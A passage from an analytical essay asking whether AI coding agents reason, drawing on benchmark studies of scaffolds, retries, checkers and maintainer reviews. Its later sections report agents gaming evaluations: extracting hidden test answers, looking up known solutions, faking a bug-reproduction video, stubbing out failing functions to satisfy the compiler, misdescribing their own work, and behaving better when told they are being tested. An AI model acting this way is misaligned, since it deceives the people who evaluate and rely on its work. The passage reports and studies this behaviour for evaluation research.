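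The latest comparison is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, another plain loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe, a more complicated scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

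A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain this. When METR raised the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the horizon barely changed. But the commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for work in which a person checks in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. The result therefore applies to agents working alone, and a commercial scaffold might still help a programmer working alongside the agent. Some programmers doubt that it would. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, complains that the models do "the heavy lifting" while the surrounding software holds them back. In one case, a scaffold split a feature into ten subtasks that could have run in parallel, then worked through them one at a time.

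Scaffolds still matter. Triframe includes a good deal of search, and preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. Epoch AI also reports that scores on its version of SWE-bench Verified rose significantly after an update that came with a better scaffold. A bad scaffold can prevent a model from doing what it is able to do. But crediting the scaffold with the reasoning would require evidence that a good scaffold contributes something the model lacks, and mini-SWE-agent has very little to contribute.

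### One pass over the code

The loop itself might be what makes the scaffold useful. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with and without it. Running in mini-SWE-agent, the model fixed 31% of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They then gave it each issue with 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that the human patch had changed, and asked for a complete patch in a single reply. It fixed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an Alibaba model tested only with single replies, fixed 7%.

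Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing a task into short steps and do little reasoning over large amounts of code at once. The agents' complete conversations generally stayed below 20,000 tokens. This partly supports the system-level reply, since GPT-5 nano on its own produced nothing that worked. But mini-SWE-agent has no code for dividing a task. The model chose which files to open, which parts to read and when to stop reading, so if dividing the task explains the success, the success should be credited to the model.

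Many of the single-reply patches failed because they gave the wrong line numbers or referred to files that do not exist. An agent edits files directly, so it doesn't have to count lines, and it can run the program to see what happens. The fall from 31% to zero therefore combines the effects of removing the loop with those of a long input, an awkward output format and having no way to run the code. A cleaner experiment would show the model only the relevant files and accept an edit in any form. Stronger models also do better without the loop. In an earlier test with a similar design, which Raju and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the tasks in one reply.

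Raju and colleagues support their conclusion with the length of the agents' runs. DeepSeek R1 used an average of 8,538 tokens when it succeeded and 15,554 when it failed, which might mean that long inputs confuse the model. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that task difficulty is a better explanation. All 19 of their agents took more steps when they failed, but they also took more steps on harder tasks. When several agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps on average than those that failed. The more persistent agents also tended to have stronger models, which weakens this comparison, but it still makes it unlikely that long runs cause most of the failures.

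### Letting the model keep its notes

The setup had a larger effect in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's model, 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's software. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, which ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also came from the adapted setup, and the model scored 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures relayed in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The press took the difference as proof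 that the scaffold was responsible for the high scores, as in The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

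Neither change gives the model information about the games or searches for moves for it. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier observations and reasoning. A chess player who had to forget his analysis after every move would also play much worse, and if memory aids let him keep it, we would still credit the analysis to him. ARC Prize also has a fair reason to report the standard score. The standard setup gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage under those conditions.

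Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole difference between the standard and adapted setups. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one, though it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of long conversations may have mattered more, but ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which is reasonable because the human players had no computer. But the model wrote those tools itself, and even without tools it kept track of the games in a compact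 notation of its own. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as a vindication of his view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

### What retries can and cannot do

Simple arithmetic sets a limit on how much retries can explain. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. The attempt is wrong with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

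pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, fifty attempts will include a right answer 92% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, fifty attempts will include a right answer about once in 20,000 times, and it would take about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one. A blind guesser that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would do far worse, with about a one in 10<sup>47</sup> chance per attempt of producing a particular ten-token repair.

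Retries can therefore raise a model's success rate, but only if the model can already solve the task some of the time. The formula doesn't account for how the model solves it, so a model that gets p = 0.05 by adapting templates benefits from fifty attempts exactly as much as one that gets there by reasoning.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much retries could raise the scores of models of that time. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. An issue counted as solved if any of its patches passed the benchmark's own tests, so an agent without access to those tests could not have matched the second score. If every issue had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, the formula implies that 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Since 44% remained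 unsolved, the model's chance per attempt on most of those must have been well below 1%. On a set of competition problems, the older, weaker Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000 attempts.

Most headline scores for today's agents measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Epoch AI reports DeepSWE results as the share of attempts that pass, over four runs of the whole benchmark for each model. METR averages over six runs per task, and Opus 4.6's score of 65.3% on SWE-rebench's fresh issues is an average over five runs. Some systems on SWE-bench's main leaderboard are exceptions.

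Retries would add little to Opus 4.6's SWE-rebench score. It solved only six issues in some attempts but not others, so counting the best of five attempts would raise its score from 65.3% to 70.2%. If each attempt had an independent 65.3% chance of solving any given issue, the best of five would have scored 99.5%.

A single attempt can still contain many retries, because the agent may edit the code and run it as often as its budget allows. These retries help, and they include the error recovery that lengthens an agent's horizon. But weak agents rely on them most. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78). Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on every task, while an agent running Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step. GPT-4 made its 28 syntax errors on the Django bug by retrying many times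 without knowing what was wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 gives similar evidence from outside software. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could finish. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A system that tried moves until something worked would be very unlikely to use so few.

### A model that proposes and a checker that disposes

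Kambhampati's version of the system-level reply depends more on checking than on the number of tries. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model reads a planning problem and writes a candidate plan, and separate programs called critics then examine it. The critic for correctness simulates the plan step by step against a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Other critics, which may be language models, can assess softer matters such as style. If any critic finds a fault, a controller puts the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again, until the plan passes every critic or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

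A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. With a sound checker, every plan the system outputs is correct, however unreliable the model is. This guarantee comes entirely from the checker, so Kambhampati argues that the system's success is no evidence that the model can plan.

Success in these experiments still depended heavily on the model. In Blocks World, up to 15 rounds of criticism from a checker raised GPT-4's success rate to 82%. When the researchers renamed the blocks and the moves, the same procedure reached only about 10%. The checker worked equally well in both cases, but GPT-4 produced too few plausible plans in the renamed version for the checker to find a good one. As with the pass@k formula, extra attempts help little when the model rarely produces a correct answer, even if a checker explains what was wrong after each attempt.

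Later models solved many such problems with no outside checker, so the explanation had to be extended. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam suggest that reinforcement learning compiles the checker's signal into the model. During training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. After enough rounds, the model's first guess is often one the checker would have accepted, so the model can be used without the checker.

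Developers do roughly this when they train a model on signals from checkers. But according to the system-level reply, the model succeeds only together with its checkers, whereas a model that has learned from their signals can succeed without them. The remaining dispute is whether training gave the model a large stock of answers to familiar kinds of problem, which would be template matching, or a general procedure that works on new ones. Training with checkers doesn't rule out a general procedure, since a student who practised algebra with an answer key may have learned algebra.

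The compiling account fits the weaker results of METR's agents on messy tasks. Marcus similarly expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where a program can check its answers. But any system that learns from feedback would learn most where it gets the most feedback, whether it learns templates or general procedures.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Software agents rarely have a sound checker. A proof checker comes very close, but a test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs and can pass wrong code. This matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it passes all 500 right ones and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted answers are right.

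More tries make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but whatever it accepts still has a 51% chance of being right. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that one answer is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker passes 5% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.01% |

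In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that real models do worse than this. They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and much larger sets of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Some weak models therefore could not match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited retries. If wrong answers are harmful, the best number of retries can be very small.

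An imperfect checker makes it harder to explain high scores by retries and checking alone. If a model usually guesses wrong, such a checker will let many wrong answers through, and the benchmark's graders will reject a good share of them.

### Checks the agent runs and graders it never sees

Those graders are verifiers too, but the agent can't use their results to guide its work. It can use the output of a compiler, the project's existing tests or a script it has written, whereas SWE-bench's hidden tests, METR's scoring programs and DeepSWE's behaviour checks return results only after it has finished. Developers may still adjust a scaffold after seeing its score and submit again. METR reduces this risk by choosing its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks.

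Some tests show agents part of their results as they work. The agents writing Brainfuck got a count of passed tests after each of their three submissions, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 can see when it reaches the next level. This feedback contributes to their success, though the Brainfuck agents could do little guessing with only three submissions.

The checks that an agent consults could in principle explain much of its success. Suppose an agent keeps proposing repairs until one passes its own tests, then submits it. If one in six of its proposals is right, and its tests accept every right repair and 5% of wrong ones, the agent will score 80% with the hidden graders after an average of about five proposals per task. A sceptic could fairly say that such an agent guesses and relies on its tests, rather than on reasoning, to pick out the right repair.

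This explanation works only if the tests are very good, and the model usually writes the tests itself. A model that has misunderstood a bug is likely to write a test that the wrong repair passes. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 issues that none of their 19 agents solved, although the human patches were short and simple. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed the tests they had written themselves. In 10 of the 12 cases, they had misjudged where or how far to change the program, often fixing a symptom but not its cause.

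One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution for display. It also stored the doubled value when a user saved the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time the figure was saved and reopened. The maintainers added three lines that restore the original value before saving. The agent traced the problem to the doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by changing four display-related files. Its own checks couldn't reveal the mistake because they relied on the same diagnosis. Some of these 12 failures may also come from unfair hidden tests of the kind OpenAI found, rather than from failures of understanding.

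Among the 19 agents, those that spent more of their steps on checking tended to do better (a correlation of 0.50). But one agent, which ran ByteDance's Doubao model in a scaffold called Trae, solved 78.5% of SWE-bench Verified while spending 0.1% of its recorded steps on checks. If the log is complete, nearly all of its patches were untested first proposals, so guided guessing cannot explain them. The model could still have produced them from memory, since the issues are public.

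### Programmers also use compilers

People would also do badly without their tools, and the professionals whom METR timed generally had the same tools as the agents. When a programmer writes a page of code, reads a compiler error on line 40, corrects the line and runs the tests, everyone still credits the programmer with the program. If consulting an interpreter means that a system isn't reasoning, then most working programmers aren't reasoning either.

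In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for drawing the boundary of the mind more widely. They describe a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and always carries it. They argue that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. On this view, it hardly matters whether GPT-6 Astra's notes are inside the model or in a file beside it. The system-level reply would then be true, but it would not undermine the claim that agents reason, because people are systems of the same kind.

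A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that people use their tools differently. A competent programmer can usually say why a piece of code should work before running it, and could check a short function by hand. The compiler catches slips in something the programmer already understands. A model that has to run its code to find out whether it is right may be more like a student who tries each option in a quiz until one is marked correct. Kambhampati likewise demands that a reasoner be able to establish that its hunch is right, and a long record of passing tests doesn't meet that demand.

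The answer counts somewhat against particular models. GPT-5 nano fixed nothing when it had to write a patch without running anything, and GPT-5.4 wrote very little working Brainfuck until it could experiment freely. But few programmers could write a long Brainfuck program correctly on paper, or produce a patch with the right line numbers after reading 64,000 tokens of code once. A fair comparison would put programmers and agents under the same restrictions. Researchers could ask both groups to predict what each test will print, and why, before they run it. An agent that was only guessing until the tests passed would predict badly, even if it ended with the same patch as the programmer.

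## Audits of the work that passed the tests

On SWE-bench, an agent gets credit whenever its patch passes the hidden tests. The patch may still be wrong in a way the tests miss, or the agent may have looked up the answer. Neither kind of success is evidence that the agent reasoned about the bug. To find out how often each happens, researchers have asked maintainers to review patches, written stricter tests and searched agents' logs for cheating.

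### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed agents' patches for their own projects. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. Of the 296 patches by agents, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an agent. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write proper ones.

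Maintainers differ about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

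The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

A rejected patch is a false success if it does not fix the issue, but an agent whose patch was rejected only for its style still diagnosed and repaired the fault. METR had the maintainers record why they rejected each patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. The share of false successes is therefore smaller than the half that the maintainers rejected. Still, minor objections do not explain the whole gap between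 test results and maintainers' decisions. The agents' scores fell by roughly half even when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

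An earlier, smaller study by METR, from August 2025, had a harsher result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of those four, one got the core function wrong, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

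Missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting were about as common in the four patches that passed as in the eleven that failed. In this small sample, such faults are almost no help in judging whether the agent solved the problem, so they are poor evidence that it failed to reason.

METR's staff also judged newer models' work for the November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

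### Wrong patches that pass

Other researchers have looked for functional mistakes that the tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores rise noticeably when evaluators skip the test files that the human pull request did not modify. Some patches passed all the developers' tests but were still wrong. In 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches, the agent had made an additional change to the program's behaviour and got it wrong. In other cases, vague issue descriptions misled agents.

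*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to build stricter tests. The method first traces which parts of the program a patch affects and adds tests that run those parts, since the original tests may not run them. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. The new tests must still accept correct repairs that differ from the human one. If a plausible but wrong patch can pass the original tests, an agent that has misunderstood the bug can pass them too.

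False passes make a success weaker evidence of reasoning. In the earlier illustration, success rates of 60% for a system that reasons and 3% for one that only recalls answers gave a likelihood ratio of 20. If the tests also passed 10% of wrong patches, the two systems would pass 64% and 12.7% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 5. At that error rate, no single pass could favour reasoning by more than 10 to 1, however hard the task, because a system that solved nothing would still pass a tenth of the time.

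A series of passes is much harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 37 of the 57 fresh issues it attempted, while the system that only recalls would pass about seven of them with these lenient tests.

### Cheating and the time horizon

METR says a model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. In June 2026 METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs.

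| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives a horizon about nine times as long as the longest tasks in the suite, far beyond the data used to fit the curve. The standard method may underestimate the horizon, because an agent that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the work. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that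 11.3 hours is about the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

The problem had come up before with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April. According to an AI-generated news report by Smith, that model has a horizon of about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure, and its higher score came from gaming the evaluation.

Cheating matters most on long tasks, where success is also the strongest evidence against template matching. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found cheating among apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. It also found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. Success on a long task is therefore good evidence of reasoning only after someone has checked the log for cheating.

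Agents also look up the answers to public benchmark tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful repairs. Retrieval during a run differs from contamination, because an agent can look up an answer that its model never saw in training. The audit gives another reason to doubt the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores, although an agent that could not look up the answers might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

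The rate of cheating now varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A low rate can be misleading, however. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) at first thought some reports of cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the grader's mistakes, but on closer inspection found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

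### Whether cheating takes reasoning

A score obtained by cheating is not evidence that the agent could solve the task, but the cheating itself may have taken some reasoning. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named a change and, when Luu asked for proof, produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu repeated the test by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. To make the video, the agent had to know what convincing evidence would look like.

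Instance recall is a poor explanation for cheating in a new environment. A flaw in a private test is an oversight by its designers, so nobody is likely to have published instructions for exploiting it. An agent that finds the flaw the first time it sees the test is very unlikely to be repeating a stored solution.

Template matching can explain more of the behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, and turned to more specialised methods as it continued. Gui calls this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments that did leak answers, "not a sign of intelligence". The similarity in behaviour across so many models supports this view. But the searching could also involve reasoning, since an agent cannot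 know that there is nothing to find until it has looked, and a person who wanted the answer key would also try a second place if the first was empty.

Much simpler systems have found flaws without reasoning. Rogero recalls a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The program came across this strategy more or less by accident, and training reinforced it because it scored well. An agent that exploits a new environment in a single run has had no such training there, so it must be applying something more general. That could be a broad habit of looking for the answer whenever a task is hard, or an inference from how the environment works.

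One case Rogero describes looks more like inference. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering difficult research questions, sometimes worked out which benchmark the questions came from, then found and decoded the answers. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. Each step depended on the one before. But the benchmark is public, so the model may have learned about it in training.

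By the working definition given earlier, a system that reasons changes its solution when the constraints change, such as when it is told not to cheat. In tests that METR ran in 2025, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions and between 70% and 95% with four versions that discouraged cheating. The models seem to cheat out of habit, regardless of what the task allows. However, models sometimes mention such an instruction in their written working and then break it, so they may have understood the rule and ignored it.

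The newest models may respond more to context. In one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, peralice added a line to the prompt to tell them that the test measured their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have inferred what the testers wanted, or it may have learned to behave well whenever a prompt mentions a test. Researchers could distinguish habit from inference by planting a flaw unlike those in known training environments, changing how it works between runs, and checking whether the agent's method changes with it.

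### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents deal with the consequences of their own design decisions, which repairing a single bug does not require. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch, then repeatedly extends it to meet new specifications. At each checkpoint it receives the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

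One problem asks for a program that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later versions add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

None of the 15 agents completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint still counts the tests for earlier features, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. If only the tests of core functions count, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints.

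Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code deteriorated. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For each function f, they calculate

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the proportion of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 30 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with 3 paths and 10 lines each. The large function has a mass of 300 and the small ones have about 95 together, so erosion is 76%, which was also the average for Claude Opus 4.7.

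Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written open-source Python projects, which deteriorated less often as they grew.

Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes a logic circuit simulator that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in an earlier round of tests. At one checkpoint, the agent wrote a 65-line function for reading values made up of zeros and ones. The next checkpoint introduced a third value, X. The agent copied the whole function into a 75-line version that also accepted X, when it could have added an option to the original. It duplicated the circuit-evaluation code in much the same way. Over the remaining checkpoints, it added more than 4,500 lines and never merged the two reading functions.

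A template matcher would plausibly copy a nearby function and change a few lines, which requires little understanding of how the program fits together. Restructuring the code requires the agent to see what the two cases have in common and what else depends on them. The agent's failure to restructure may therefore show that its model of the program is shallow.

But the agent may also have had no reason to restructure. It was told only to solve the problem and did not know what later specifications would require. Copying a function is also a way to add a feature without breaking an old one, and programmers in a hurry do it too. To copy the function usefully, the agent still had to work out which rules X changed. The lack of instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Orlanski and colleagues asked for good code, initial verbosity fell by up to about a third, but the code then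 deteriorated just as fast. Training that rewards passing tests may also have contributed.

Damage to older features would be better evidence than duplicated code that an agent has only a shallow model of its program. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of the new features at 28.1% of checkpoints, but it passed the tests of the older features as well at only 14.8%. So at nearly half the checkpoints where it passed all the new tests, it failed at least one older test. Some of those failures were probably mistakes left over from earlier checkpoints, and the published rates do not separate them from new damage. Researchers could separate the two by counting the tests that passed before each change and failed after it. They could also ask the agent, before it edits anything, which existing features the change might affect. An agent that copied code for convenience should be able to answer, while one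 with only a shallow model of its program should often be wrong.

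## Agents on real projects and open research problems

The agents in SlopCodeBench could not see the tests that would have shown when they broke an older feature. In May 2026, agents worked on a much larger program, with a test suite that makes more than a million separate checks. These agents saw every failure and had to fix it.

### A port of half a million lines

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from memory that the program released too early, twice or never. The language Rust prevents most of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works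 for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the account is not neutral, but it describes the failures in detail.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, they translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

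The first full draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents worked through these one part of the program at a time, then did the same with the failing tests. Two days after the first run of the full test system, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code when it passed every test on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Such estimates are unreliable, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite expected to take nine months can take two years, because the original program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Sumner reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison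 found that his copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any public release.

### What the old program supplied

Nobody had published a Rust version of Bun, so the agents cannot have recalled one. But they had a complete, working program to copy and a guide that was in effect a list of templates. A line-by-line port is the kind of large project a template matcher should do best on.

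Some of the agents' mistakes also fit that description. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check that programmers write to catch their own errors. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so that version no longer added the file. Some web pages then stopped updating properly while developers edited them. A system that matched code by its appearance would make this mistake, but a careless human translator might too, and nobody counted how many similar mistakes the agents avoided.

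The work on memory is harder to explain by templates. A line of Zig often does not show which part of the program must release a piece of memory, so the agent has to trace where the memory goes. In one translated file, the code called a library to close a channel to another program and then immediately released the channel's memory. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewing agent, which had only the changed lines and an instruction to assume they were wrong, pointed out that the library closes channels slightly later. The library would therefore use memory that no longer belonged to it and then release that memory a second time. Programmers have written a lot about both kinds of bug, so the agent may have started from a familiar pattern. It still had to combine a fact about the library with a fact about Rust to see that the pattern applied.

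The system-level reply is strongest here. The compiler and the tests found thousands of mistakes, and Sumner found problems that neither could. When told to make everything compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify it. The compiler would have accepted this. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Sumner also chose the overall method, designed the stages and watched the output for most of the 11 days.

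The tests also missed some problems. One agent set the limit on stored file names to a temporary value, with a comment that a later stage would supply the right one, but no later stage did. The limit fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit it. An agent with a plan for the whole program should have returned to the temporary value, but here each agent handled a small piece of the work, and the only reminder was a comment in one file.

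This division of labour also means that completing a year of human work does not demonstrate a one-year time horizon. The Zig files averaged about 370 lines each, and METR leaves out work that divides so easily. The port is better evidence of what agents can do on many medium-sized tasks with excellent feedback than of what one agent can do on a year-long task.

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was similar but took longer. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The old software again determined what the new software had to do, which is often the hardest decision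 in a project built from scratch.

### An algorithm that nobody had written down

Agents working on open research problems have no earlier solution to copy. In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used for decades as a working assumption about how hard certain problems are.

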